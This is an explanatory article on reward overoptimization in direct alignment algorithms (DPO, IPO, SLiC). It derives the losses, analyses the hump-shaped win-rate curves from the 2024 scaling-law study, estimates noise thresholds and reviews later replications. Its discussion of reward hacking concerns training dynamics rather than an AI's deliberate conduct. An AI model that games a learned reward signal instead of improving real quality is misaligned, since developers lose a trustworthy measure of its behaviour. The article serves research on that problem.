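# Hump-shaped quality curves and scaling-law fits for DPO, IPO and SLiC

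## What do DPO, IPO and SLiC optimise, and what is a KL budget?

Direct alignment algorithms (DAAs) train a language model on human preferences without first building a separate model of those preferences. Three such methods are Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) and Sequence Likelihood Calibration (SLiC), and versions of all three for human preference data appeared in 2023. They offered a substitute that takes less compute than reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers had been using to turn pretrained language models into assistants.

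RLHF trains a reward model to imitate human judgements and then optimises the language model against it. Past some point the reward model's scores keep rising while real quality stalls or falls. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) reports the same problem in direct alignment algorithms (DAAs), even though they have no separate reward model to exploit. In its experiments, judged quality rose and then fell as the trained model moved away from its starting point, often before training had completed one pass through the data.

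### From a preference pair to a loss

Each training example has a prompt, two answers to it, and a label showing which answer a person preferred. In the summarisation data behind most of the curves, the prompt is a Reddit post and the answers are short summaries. The symbol y_w denotes the preferred answer and y_l the rejected one.

Learning from such pairs requires some assumption about where the labels come from. The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons. Each answer has a hidden number attached, its reward r, and the chance that a person prefers one answer to another depends only on the gap between their rewards:

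P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred. With a reward gap of 1, the higher-reward response has a 73% chance, and with a gap of 2 it has an 88% chance. The chance would reach 100% only with an infinite gap.

RLHF estimates r from the labelled pairs. It then adjusts the model in training, the policy π, to maximise expected reward minus a penalty for drift:

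E[r(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref), with y sampled from π

The reference model π_ref is a frozen copy of the policy, taken after supervised fine-tuning. The penalty is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over answers sampled from the policy. The coefficient β sets the weight of this penalty.

This problem has an exact solution, and Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, give a short proof. Divide the objective by β and put both terms under one average:

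E[ log( π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / π(y) ) ]

The numerator does not sum to one over all answers, so it is not yet a probability distribution. Dividing it by its own sum, Z, makes it one; call the result π_r. The objective then equals log Z − KL(π ‖ π_r). The policy has no influence on Z, and a KL divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when the two distributions coincide. So the best policy is π_r itself:

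π_r(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

The ideal policy is the reference model with its probabilities shifted towards high-reward answers, and a smaller β shifts them further. If two answers' rewards differ by 0.1, the odds of the better answer relative to the worse one increase by a factor of about 2.7 at β = 0.1 and about 1.2 at β = 0.5.

The formula is hard to use directly, because Z is a sum over every text the model could possibly write. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, got round this by solving for the reward instead of the policy:

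r(y) = β · log(π_r(y)/π_ref(y)) + β · log Z

Bradley-Terry needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and Z is the same for both answers, so it cancels. What is left is

r(y_w) − r(y_l) = βρ, where ρ = log(π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)) − log(π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l))

The log-ratio margin ρ is how much more the policy has raised the log-probability of the preferred answer than that of the rejected one, relative to the reference model. It depends only on log-probabilities that a language model can compute in one pass. Replacing the reward gap in the reward model's training loss with βρ gives the DPO loss on the policy, −log σ(βρ). The term β · log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) acts as a reward for a single answer and is called the implicit reward.

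Nothing in the last step depends on the logistic function in particular. Averaging g(βρ) over the dataset, for some other convex function g, gives a different algorithm of the same type. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, worked out this family. Its members are classification losses that statisticians had been using for decades:

| Method | g(x), with x = βρ | Statistical ancestor |
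|---|---|---|
| DPO | −log σ(x) | logistic regression |
| IPO | (x − 1)² | least squares |
| SLiC | max(0, 1 − x) | support vector machine |

*Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) also treats DPO as a binary predictor that takes a prompt with two answers as input and whose score comes from the policy.

The derivation links the DPO loss to the RLHF objective only at the loss's global minimum, and Azar and colleagues point out that such a minimum may not exist. If one answer beats another every time in the data, which is common in datasets with a single label per pair, fitting the Bradley-Terry model requires an infinite reward gap, and the best policy gives the losing answer zero probability whatever the value of β.

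DPO's equivalence with RLHF also fails when the policy is not flexible enough to represent π_r. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives a toy example with three answers and a policy that has one adjustable parameter. With ten comparisons of each pair, DPO put most weight on the second answer and reached an average true reward of 1.17. With five, five and fifty comparisons of the three pairs, it switched to the first answer, and the reward dropped to about 0.9. A reward model with a free value for each answer, followed by exact optimisation, would be less sensitive to how often each pair was compared. Real language models have billions of parameters, so the size of this effect in practice is an open question.

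### The IPO target and its two conventions

The squared loss is easier to interpret after a small rearrangement:

(βρ − 1)² = β² · (ρ − 1/β)²

IPO is therefore a regression of the log-ratio margin onto a fixed target, 1/β, which is 10 at β = 0.1 and 100 at β = 0.01. The loss penalises margins above the target as well as those below it. Azar and colleagues designed it this way so that the regularisation would keep working even when the labels are unanimous. Their simplest example has two answers, one of which always wins, and a uniform reference model. DPO ends up giving the winner a probability of 1 whatever the regularisation strength, while IPO gives it 0.62 when their coefficient, τ, equals 1.

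That τ differs from the β in the table. The loss with τ regresses ρ onto 1/(2τ), so the two versions have the same target when β = 2τ. The factor of two comes from counting each pair in both orders. The target is 1/τ with the winner first and 0 with the loser first, and the total squared error is smallest halfway between them. The factors in front of the square also differ, which changes the scale of the loss but not where its minimum is.

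Some later papers, such as *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025), keep the halved target but write it with β, as 1/(2β). An IPO run "at β = 0.1" may therefore have a target margin of 10 or 5, depending on which formula the code uses. The 2024 overoptimization study writes the loss as (x − 1)², which gives a target margin of 10.

### One pair with numbers

Suppose the reference model assigns log-probability −42 to the preferred summary and −38 to the rejected one, which makes the rejected one more likely. After some training, the policy assigns them −40 and −41. The log-ratios are then +2 for the preferred summary and −3 for the rejected one, so ρ = 2 − (−3) = 5.

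With β = 0.1, the implicit rewards are +0.2 and −0.3, so the gap between them is βρ = 0.5. Under Bradley-Terry, that gap corresponds to a 62% chance that a person prefers y_w. The DPO loss is −log σ(0.5) ≈ 0.47, the IPO loss is (0.5 − 1)² = 0.25, and the SLiC loss is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The rearranged IPO formula gives the same IPO loss, 0.01 × (5 − 10)² = 0.25.

The values at other margins show where the losses part ways:

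| ρ (at β = 0.1) | DPO | IPO | SLiC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (start of training) | 0.69 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.47 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 0.13 | 1.00 | 0 |

All three losses fall until the margin reaches 10. Beyond that, SLiC stays flat, IPO rises, and DPO keeps falling towards zero without reaching it. Lowering β to 0.01 stretches the curves along the margin axis by a factor of ten, which moves the IPO and SLiC targets to ρ = 100. At the same margin of 5, the losses are then 0.67 for DPO, 0.90 for IPO and 0.95 for SLiC, barely below their values at a margin of zero. The comparison of the losses covers their slopes, which drive the updates.

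If the policy's log-probabilities were instead −44 and −45, both summaries would be less likely than under the reference model. The log-ratios would be −2 and −7, but ρ would still be 5 and every loss would be unchanged, because the losses depend only on the difference between the two log-ratios. The probability lost by the two summaries would go to other texts, and g(βρ) would be the same whether those texts were good or gibberish.

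### Which SLiC?

The name covers more than one loss. In the original method for human feedback, which Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, introduced, the loss for a pair is

max(0, δ − log π(y_w) + log π(y_l)) − λ · log π(y_target)

The SLiC loss doesn't use a reference model. Its first term is a hinge on the policy's raw log-probabilities, with the margin δ set to 1. The second term is ordinary supervised training on a good answer. It is meant to keep the policy near its starting point, much as a KL penalty would, but without holding a second copy of the model in memory.

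In *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization* (2023), Liu, Zhao and colleagues, several of whom had worked on SLiC-HF, introduced the SLiC variant that the later experiments use. They divided the policy's probabilities by the reference model's inside the hinge, called the result "hinge-norm", and described it as the support-vector counterpart of DPO. They also dropped the supervised term because they found it made no significant difference to their final metrics.

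Rafailov and colleagues call this version, max(0, 1 − βρ), SLiC in the 2024 study. According to the *DPO Trainer* documentation, Hugging Face's training library also offers it as the "hinge" option, where β is the reciprocal of the margin.

The example pair shows that normalising by the reference model changes when the loss reaches zero. Before training, the original hinge term is 1 + 42 − 38 = 5. It falls to zero once the policy assigns log-probabilities of −40 to the preferred summary and −41 to the rejected one, making the preferred summary about 2.7 times as likely. At that point the reference-normalised hinge with β = 0.1 is still 0.5. It reaches zero only when ρ = 10, which means the odds between the two summaries have shifted by a factor of about 22,000 relative to the reference model. Results for "SLiC" in the overoptimization literature are for this second loss, and there is no particular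 reason to expect the original, with its supervised anchor, to produce the same curve.

### Drift, budgets and scores

KL divergence is the standard measure of how far a policy has moved from the reference model. For example, if the reference model splits its probability 50/50 between two answers and the policy splits it 90/10, the divergence is 0.9 × log(1.8) + 0.1 × log(0.2) ≈ 0.37 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). This calculation averages over the policy's own answers, which is what KL means here unless otherwise noted. Averaging over the reference model's answers instead gives 0.51 nats.

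Summing over all possible texts is infeasible for a language model, so experimenters estimate the KL divergence by sampling answers and averaging the log-ratio. The 2024 study did this on 256 held-out prompts. A divergence of 25 nats means that a typical sampled answer is about 70 billion times as likely under the policy as under the reference model. Over a 40-token summary, that averages about 0.6 nats a token, which means each token's probability slightly less than doubles. Most of the plots have d, the square root of the KL divergence, on the horizontal axis, so 25 nats appears as d = 5. This convention comes from Gao, Schulman and Hilton's 2023 work on reward models, whose formulas use d.

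A KL budget can mean either the amount of drift that a setting allows or the amount that a run has used. In RLHF, β multiplies a KL term that the algorithm estimates on fresh samples throughout training. In a DAA, β multiplies a margin on the fixed pairs in the dataset, and the loss contains no KL term. Tang and colleagues show that the regularisation from these pairs generally differs from the KL penalty in the RLHF objective. "Wide budget" therefore refers to a small β chosen before training, and "KL reached" refers to the divergence measured afterwards.

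The vertical axis measures quality. Ideally, many people would judge every checkpoint, but that is too expensive, so experimenters use a substitute they call the gold score. It may come from a reward model that was not used in training. More often it is a win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers the policy's answer to a fixed comparison answer. In the 2024 study, the judge is GPT-4 Turbo and the comparison answer is the summary in the dataset, so 50% means parity with that summary. With 256 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about three percentage points, so a slight dip in a curve may be noise.

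Calling either stand-in "gold" overstates its reliability. Zhao and colleagues measured win rates with a ranking model that matched human labels on 73% of held-out pairs. Systematic bias in a judge can change the shape of a quality curve just as a real change in quality can.

### Overoptimization without a proxy

In RLHF, overoptimisation is straightforward to define because there are two scores to compare. Optimisation raises the proxy score, which comes from the learned reward model. The gold score also rises at first, and overoptimisation is the later stretch where it falls while the proxy score keeps rising.

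Without a reward model, one of the two lines, the proxy reward, is missing. Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, remarked that this makes the problem "harder to define", and Rafailov and colleagues wrote a few months later that reward hacking is "not well-defined" for DAAs. The implicit reward of an answer y, β · log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), can't serve as the proxy. Its average over the policy's own answers is, by definition, β times the KL divergence, so plotting it against KL divergence would only plot the divergence against a multiple of itself.

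RLHF optimises the policy against a fixed reward model, whereas DPO's implicit reward changes with every update. At every step of DPO training, the policy is the exact optimum of the RLHF objective for its current implicit reward. One could freeze the implicit reward from a finished run and optimise a second policy against it, but that would be RLHF.

The working definition therefore describes overoptimization without specifying its mechanism, as further training or drift that lowers the gold score after its peak. Experimenters can measure that for any algorithm. However, a falling curve does not by itself show whether a policy is exploiting errors in a learned reward or has overfitted a finite set of pairs. For DAAs the distinction is blurry anyway, since the policy and the reward are one network.

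Soon after DPO appeared, the AI safety researcher Adam Gleave suspected that reward hacking was still present but had become implicit rather than explicit. He reasoned that DPO's loss comes from the same KL-regularised objective as RLHF, so the resulting incentives should be similar. He said he was far from confident about this and suggested testing it with the methods of Gao, Schulman and Hilton. The 2024 study is close to the test he proposed.

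## Does quality rise and then fall as the KL budget grows?

Rafailov and colleagues found that quality rises and then falls as the KL budget grows for DPO, IPO and SLiC. They trained 63 models under different settings and plotted how often a judge preferred each model's summaries against the model's KL divergence from its starting point. The overall pattern is believable, but individual curves are less reliable because each point comes from one training run and 256 judgements.

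### The 63 runs

The experiment covers every combination of the three losses, seven values of β and three model sizes, for a total of 63 runs. The models are the 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameter versions of Pythia, a family of open language models from the research group EleutherAI.

Each model was first trained with supervised fine-tuning on TL;DR, the Reddit summarisation dataset. It was then trained for one pass on about 92,000 pairs of summaries with preference labels, which OpenAI had released with its 2020 work on learning to summarise from human feedback. With 128 pairs per batch, this took roughly 720 updates. The learning rate rose to a peak of 5 × 10⁻⁷ over the first 150 updates, about a fifth of the run.

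The team took these settings from the original DPO code and kept them for every loss and every β. That makes the runs easy to compare, but IPO and SLiC were trained with settings chosen for DPO. Kruzhilov (2026) showed in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* that, at a fixed learning rate, β alone does not determine the KL reached, so d has to be measured for each run.

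### How a run becomes a point

After the epoch, the trained model writes summaries for the 256 held-out posts. It samples at temperature 1.0, so it draws each token from its unaltered probabilities, and it may write up to 512 tokens. The KL estimate from these summaries gives d, the point's horizontal position.

The vertical position is the win rate against the dataset summaries, with GPT-4 Turbo (the version of 9 April 2024) as the judge.

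In an invented example, the samples from one run have an average log-ratio of 36 nats and win 141 of the 256 comparisons, which puts the run at d = 6 with a win rate of 55%. A second run, with a smaller β, reaches 81 nats and wins 120 comparisons, which puts it at d = 9 with a win rate of 47%. The win rate is eight percentage points lower in the second run, but whether a drop of that size reflects a real difference in quality depends on the sampling error.

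Language models used as judges often favour an answer because of its position in the prompt, so the researchers swapped the two summaries at random. Swapping turns position bias into random noise, which pulls every win rate towards 50%, but it doesn't make any single verdict more accurate. If position alone settled a fifth of the verdicts, true win rates of 60% and 40% would be measured as 58% and 42%. A hump would therefore look somewhat flatter, with its peak in the same place.

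Sampling at temperature 1.0 also affects the height of the curves. Its advantage is that the win rate and the KL estimate describe the same distribution of answers. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) also trains a Pythia model on TL;DR and measures KL at temperature 1, but it takes its win rates from greedy decoding, where the model always picks the most likely next token. Win rates from the two papers are therefore not directly comparable, even though the task and the model family are the same.

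The seven points for one loss and one model size come from seven separately trained models, so a curve through them does not show how any one model changes during training. A second set of plots adds four checkpoints from within each run, which are relevant to how early quality peaks. At d = 0 the policy is still the reference model, so the curves for all three losses start at the same point for each model size.

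### The hump

The paper reports a "hump-shaped pattern" in performance for every loss. Runs with a large β stay near the reference model. As β shrinks, the KL divergence from the reference model grows, and win rates first improve and then get worse. The plot's horizontal axis is d, the square root of the KL divergence, which compresses the right-hand side, so the step from d = 5 to d = 10 covers 25 to 100 nats.

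The 1B model shows signs of overoptimization almost immediately, while the researchers report little or none in the 6.9B model trained with IPO. So although the hump is reported for "all objectives", quality does not decline markedly in all nine combinations of loss and model size.

Rafailov and colleagues also plotted the same runs against a second measure of drift. They took the preferred summaries in held-out data, rather than samples from the policy, and measured how much less likely they were under the policy than under the reference model. The average approximates the KL divergence from the reference model to the policy, the opposite direction from the first measure. Win rates again rose and then dipped, so the hump is unlikely to come from the way the team estimated drift. But the second plot isn't further evidence that quality falls, because it uses the same win rates, with the same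 errors.

The dotted curves through the points on these plots are fits of a formula from research on reward models. When its coefficient b is positive, the formula can only rise and then fall, so only the points can show whether there is a hump.

The paper gives the win rates only as points on plots, and the text does not list the seven β values, the heights of the peaks or the size of any decline. This makes it more useful to know how large a decline would have to be before noise stops being a good explanation.

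### How large a drop could noise produce?

The standard error of a win rate near 50% is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 256), or 3.1 percentage points. It is nearly the same, 2.9 points, at a true win rate of 30%. Errors along the horizontal axis matter less. If the log-ratios of single answers had a standard deviation of 16 nats, the average over 256 answers would be off by about 1 nat, which would move a point at d = 6 by less than 0.1.

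The vertical errors of two runs combine to 4.4 points for the difference between them. If two runs picked in advance are equally good, noise will make the second look worse by 7.3 points or more one time in twenty.

But the peak is whichever of the seven runs scored highest, and a run whose random error raised its score is more likely to be the highest. If drift made no difference and the seven models were equally good, the highest score would still be 4.2 points above the true value on average, and therefore also 4.2 points above the run with the smallest β. So a fall of four points between the peak and the end of the curve is about what a flat curve would show. Noise alone would produce a fall of about 10 points or more only one time in twenty.

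| Comparison | Drop that noise alone would reach one time in twenty |
|---|---|
| Two runs picked in advance | 7.3 points |
| Highest of seven runs and the run with the smallest β | 10.1 points |
| The same, if repeated training runs also varied by 2 points | 12.0 points |
| Highest of seven and the smallest β, with 1,024 prompts and no variation between training runs | 5.1 points |

The invented pair of runs above, at 55% and 47%, would pass the first test and fail the second.

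These thresholds treat the errors of different runs as independent, which is probably too strict. Rafailov and colleagues describe one sample of 256 prompts for all their evaluations. If they used the same prompts for every model, an unusually difficult set would lower all the points together without changing the curve's shape. The gap between two models would then depend only on the prompts where they got different verdicts. Suppose there are 100 of these, and the model at the peak wins 60 while the other wins 40. The gap is then 7.8 points with a standard error of 3.9 points, compared with 4.4 for independent samples. The paper reports no comparison of this kind, so the gain in precision is unknown.

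Training also adds noise. Two runs with identical settings but different random seeds produce different models, and the paper has one run per configuration and no error bars. In the paper's checklist, Rafailov and colleagues explain that they had limited money and computing power and used them to cover more configurations. (Each 6.9B run needed four A100 GPUs.) This seems a sensible trade for tracing the shape of a curve, since neighbouring points partly substitute for repeated runs. But a single run is a poor basis for claims about any one point. The third row of the table uses an illustrative seed-to-seed standard deviation of 2 points, and these experiments don't show whether the real figure is smaller or larger.

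Using more prompts would have been a simpler way to reduce the error. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* uses data whose public copy has 83,800 validation pairs, so the supply of posts was hardly the constraint. The end-of-epoch results alone needed 63 × 256 comparisons, or about 16,000 calls to the judge, and halving the error would have taken four times as many.

### Which declines are real?

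By itself, an interior peak is weak evidence that quality rises and then falls. If seven models are equally good and their scores differ only by random error, the highest score falls between the two ends five times out of seven. Nine such curves would all have interior peaks about 5% of the time, so even that result would be only moderately surprising.

The order of the points is more informative. Of the 5,040 possible orderings of seven points, only 62 (1.2%) rise to an interior peak and then fall, with no other reversals. A few curves like that would be hard to attribute to luck. A single large decline is weak evidence, because the chance that at least one of nine flat curves shows a drop of 10 points or more is 37%. The chance that three or more do is below 1%, if their errors are independent.

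The team describes the decline for IPO at 6.9B as slight or absent, so a flat or still-rising curve remains possible there. For the other eight combinations, the published text supports a decline but not its size, and each decline must pass the 10-point test to be established on its own. The evidence for the hump is that the same bend appears across different losses and model sizes, with a similar pattern in the intermediate checkpoints. Random errors would be unlikely to produce that shape so consistently.

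However, a systematic error could bend every curve down. This would happen if GPT-4 Turbo undervalued some feature of the summaries that heavily drifted models write, and adding prompts or seeds would not reveal it. The random swaps correct only for position bias. Answer length is the obvious candidate for such a feature, and there is separate research on it.

The location of the peak is less certain than its existence. The true curve is almost level near the top of a hump, so neighbouring runs differ by less than the sampling error. The run that scores highest may therefore be one or two β values away from the best one, and its measured win rate will tend to be too high. A developer who picked β from such a sweep should measure that run again on fresh prompts before quoting its win rate.

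### A second model and a second dataset

All of this evidence comes from one model family and one summarisation task. The final version of Rafailov and colleagues' paper, presented at NeurIPS 2024, has an appendix that changes both. In it, they train Gemma2-2B, an open Google model with about two billion parameters, on Anthropic's helpful-harmless data. The data contains conversations with an assistant in which people chose the more helpful or the less harmful of two replies. An earlier submission of the paper includes the Pythia runs but not this check.

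The appendix plots KL divergence against GPT-4 win rate for several values of β, shows the same trade-off, and concludes that the trend is "not specific to a single model or dataset". That conclusion is reasonable, within limits. If the hump had depended on some quirk of TL;DR or Pythia, it should have disappeared here, because dialogue is a much less uniform task than summarising a Reddit post, and Gemma2 is a newer model than Pythia with a different training history.

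The check is still small. It covers DPO and SLiC at one model size but leaves out IPO, the loss for which the main sweep gives the weakest evidence of a decline. The appendix does not give the number of prompts or any separate training settings, so the noise is harder to assess than in the main experiment, and the judge again comes from the GPT-4 family. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) reports a similar pattern over several epochs, with DPO's win rate rising and then dropping for every base model in its tests.

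### Why the loss permits it

Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to the loss, which constrains only differences between answers in the dataset. The dataset contains a tiny fraction of what a model could write, and some policies that reach the same loss give a lot of probability to answers outside it. They suggest that shifting a little probability to such answers may be necessary for improvement, but that shifting too much is likely to do harm.

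Their smallest example has one prompt and three possible answers. The dataset holds two comparisons that contradict each other: one person preferred y₁ to y₂, and another preferred y₂ to y₁. Nobody ever compared y₃ with anything. The DPO loss for the two comparisons is

−log σ(βρ) − log σ(−βρ)

where ρ is the log-ratio margin of y₁ over y₂. The loss is smallest at ρ = 0, where it equals 2 log 2 ≈ 1.39 whatever the value of β. If the reference model gives y₁ and y₂ equal probability, any policy that also treats them equally reaches that minimum. The policy (0.5, 0.5, 0) does, and so does (0, 0, 1), which always produces the answer that no one has evaluated. (Strictly, the second policy is a limit, because the log of zero is undefined.)

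The KL divergence can differ between policies that have the same DPO loss. With a uniform reference model, (0.5, 0.5, 0) is 0.41 nats away and (0, 0, 1) is 1.10 nats away. A separate reward model trained on the same two labels would also have no information about y₃, but RLHF would still subtract 1.10β from the objective for moving all the probability to y₃, while the DPO loss would not change.

For larger datasets, the argument uses a matrix with one row for each comparison and one column for each possible prompt-answer pair. Each row has +1 for the preferred answer, −1 for the rejected one and zeros elsewhere. Because there are vastly more columns than rows, the policy's log-probabilities can change in many directions without changing any margin. The formal result also requires that some of those directions lower the probability of answers in the data. Contradictory labels are a simple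 way to meet this condition. The lost probability can then go to unseen answers.

This proves that bad minima exist, but training need not end up in one. In the three-answer case, a policy that starts at (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) would stay there, because it is already at the minimum and the gradients from the two comparisons cancel. In a real language model, answers share parameters, so an update on one pair also changes the probabilities of texts outside the data.

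To test whether training moves probability to unseen answers, the researchers built a toy problem in which a small recurrent network chooses among three actions three times in a row, giving 27 possible paths. They fine-tuned the network on three of the paths, then trained it on a single preference between two of those three, with β at 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5. DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved a substantial share of the probability to paths outside the training data, often to just a few of them. Results varied a good deal between repeated runs, and in some DPO runs the preferred path kept much of its probability. The researchers used only one preference, an extreme shortage of data, to exaggerate the effect. The toy paths also have no quality score, so the experiment supports the first half of the explanation, that probability moves to unseen answers, but doesn't show how much of the fall in win rates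 this explains.

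## Does the same shape appear with other models, datasets and judges?

The same shape mostly appears with other models, datasets and judges. Two other groups traced curves that rise and then fall, using different model families and judges other than GPT-4. A third group found that DPO's win rate collapsed when β was small or training ran for several epochs. Results from sweeps on newer models are less clear. Some are consistent with a shallow decline, and one sweep from October 2026 showed no decline as β shrank, although it used a form of DPO that collects new preference pairs during training.

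### Four datasets and a gold preference model

Tang, Guo and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran the widest of these tests at about the same time as the Pythia sweep. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024), they trained policies with the IPO loss on four datasets: OpenAI's summarisation pairs, Anthropic's helpfulness data, Anthropic's harmlessness data, and comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two anonymous chatbots. The main policies had 770 million parameters, fewer than the smallest model in the Pythia sweep.

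Before training any policy, the team trained an 11-billion-parameter preference model on the original human choices and used it to relabel every training pair. They then trained the policies on the new labels and used the same preference model to judge the policies' answers. The preference model is therefore a gold model in the strict sense, because its preferences are the ground truth within the experiment. Gao, Schulman and Hilton had used a similar arrangement to study reward models.

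The offline runs varied β (0.1, 0.5 and 1), the learning rate and the length of training (4,000 or 20,000 updates of 32 pairs). These β values are large. Even β = 0.1 sets a target margin of only 5 under the halved IPO target in the paper's appendix. (The main text gives the target as β/2, presumably a misprint, because a larger β would then loosen the constraint, the reverse of what the paper describes.) The wide spread of KL values is probably due in large part to the learning rates and the long runs.

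On all four datasets, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. Online training, in which the policy keeps generating new answers and a separate preference model labels them, followed the same pattern. Its win rate peaked higher on every dataset and was generally higher at equal KL.

These measurements are more precise than those in the Pythia sweep because each win rate uses 2,048 prompts. For win rates near 50%, the standard error is 1.1 points instead of 3.1, and the one-in-twenty threshold for comparing two checkpoints picked in advance is 2.6 points instead of 7.3. The prompts also come from the training data, so unfamiliar prompts can't explain the decline.

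The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of drift, though. Each plot pools checkpoints from all the offline settings. The points furthest to the right probably come from high learning rates and long training, which may harm a policy for reasons that have little to do with drift. The paper also shows its declines only as points on plots. Its win rates aren't comparable with those of other studies, because they were measured against an unusually strong opponent, a policy the team had trained online against the gold model.

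In one variation, Tang and colleagues used policies already trained online to write both answers to each prompt, and the gold model labelled the pairs. Although these answers were much better than the original ones, offline IPO on the new pairs improved only slightly on the starting model, and its win rate stayed low as KL increased. Pairs with one answer from the starting model worked better. The researchers suggest that offline training benefits from answers close to those the policy already writes. The rising half of the hump therefore depends on the data as much as the falling half does.

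### Three seeds on a Llama model

*Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) used the gold-model design with a newer policy, much smaller values of β and three random seeds. The policy was Llama-3.2-3B, an open model from Meta with about three billion parameters, and the data were TL;DR and Anthropic's helpful-harmless conversations. The gold model, a reward model built on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, labelled the preferences and scored the results. In the main summarisation experiment, the policies trained for two epochs at β = 0.01, 0.05 or 0.1. The win rate was the share of comparisons in which the gold model scored the policy's summary above the preferred one in the dataset.

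At β = 0.01, DPO drifted far from the reference model and its win rate fell after an early peak. Most remedies from earlier papers didn't prevent this, including one that adds a supervised loss to DPO, much like the second term of the original SLiC, and another that penalises length. The exception was χPO, which *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* introduced. Its penalty rises steeply for answers that the policy makes far more likely than the reference model does.

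At β = 0.1, by contrast, DPO and the other baselines moved less far from the reference model than the group's own method and had lower win rates, which suggests that they could have gained from moving further. The same family of methods can therefore drift too far at the low end of a tenfold range of β and too little at the high end, as expected if quality follows a hump-shaped curve.

The group's own method weights each pair's loss by how much more or less likely the two answers are under the policy than under the reference model, and limits extreme weights. Pairs that the policy would no longer write lose their influence, and the drift stops at d ≈ 5.5, a KL divergence of about 30 nats. That figure may not transfer to other experiments, because the KL estimator printed in the appendix inverts one probability ratio. If the code has the same error, the true divergence is much smaller.

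With three seeds, a peak is less likely to be due to chance than in the Pythia sweep. But the sampling settings could make the measured decline milder than at temperature 1.0. The gold model scored answers sampled at temperature 0.7 with the least likely tokens excluded, and some of a drifting policy's worst output may contain those tokens.

### How far can the win rate fall?

Most of these declines exist only as points on plots. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* gives numbers for its DPO baseline, a Pythia-1B model trained on TL;DR with GPT-4o as the judge. Each entry is the average win rate over three seeds, with its standard error:

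| β | 1 epoch | 2 epochs | 4 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 55.8% ± 2.1 | 50.3% ± 0.8 | 38.0% ± 0.7 |
| 0.005 | 14.7% ± 3.9 | 3.4% ± 1.5 | 0.5% ± 0.2 |

Cutting β tenfold lowered the win rate by 41 points after one epoch, about nine standard errors. Training for four epochs instead of one at β = 0.05 lowered it by 18 points. Noise of the size estimated for the Pythia sweep could not produce either drop. In the worst cell, the judge preferred the model's summary about once in 200 comparisons.

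This experiment nearly replicates the smallest-model DPO runs in the 2024 sweep, with a different GPT-4 model as judge, and shows that the decline can be large. It doesn't show the rising half of the curve, because two values of β are too few to locate a peak.

A standard error of 2.1 points over three seeds implies a standard deviation of about 3.6 points between individual runs, including noise from judging. At β = 0.005 and one epoch, the standard deviation is nearly 7 points. Results at the small-β end of a single-seed curve may therefore be considerably less reliable than the number of prompts suggests.

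### Shallower peaks on newer models

*The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2025) has the largest collection of β sweeps. It compares eight alignment losses, including DPO and IPO, and the experiments took about 651 GPU-days. One set of runs trained Llama 3.2 3B on TL;DR. Three others trained Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 61,000 preference pairs covering instruction following, code, creative writing and mathematics.

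For DPO and IPO they tried six values of β, from 0.1 down to 0.001 for DPO and 0.0007 for IPO, with three or four learning rates each. GPT-4o compared the summaries with reference summaries on 500 posts. For the UltraFeedback models, the scores were win rates on two benchmarks with language-model judges, AlpacaEval 2 (corrected for answer length) and ArenaHard. The best values of β were:

| Loss | Llama 3.2 3B, TL;DR | Llama 3.2 3B, UltraFeedback | Llama 3.1 8B, UltraFeedback | Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback |
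|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.003 | 0.005 |
| IPO | 0.005 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

The smallest β was never the best. If β made no difference, the best of six values would lie between the two ends two-thirds of the time, and all eight best values would do so about 4% of the time. This is moderate evidence for an interior peak, but we can infer little from it about how far quality falls beyond the peak. Three of the four best values for IPO are 0.001, only slightly above the neighboring value of 0.0007.

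Scores near the top were also close together. On AlpacaEval 2, the best DPO setting for the 8B model scored 26.8%, and the top three averaged 26.2%. For IPO, the figures were 28.2% and 27.1%. These scores would fit either a broad hump or a plateau with a steep edge outside the tested range. Gorbatovski and colleagues note that losses with a reference model, such as DPO and IPO, were generally less likely to reduce quality than losses without one.

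We can't tell from their plots of quality against KL whether quality eventually falls as KL increases, because the plots show Pareto fronts. A Pareto front leaves out any run that has higher KL and lower quality than another run, so it ends at the highest quality reached and can't show a decline after that.

The sweeps show that the effect of a given β depends on the experimental setup. At β = 0.005, DPO on Pythia-1B collapsed to a 14.7% win rate, yet the same β was the best of six for DPO on Mistral 7B. The two experiments differ in model, data, learning rate and judge, so comparing them doesn't show which of these matters. Even on the same model, Llama 3.2 3B, the best β for DPO was one-fifth as large on UltraFeedback as on TL;DR.

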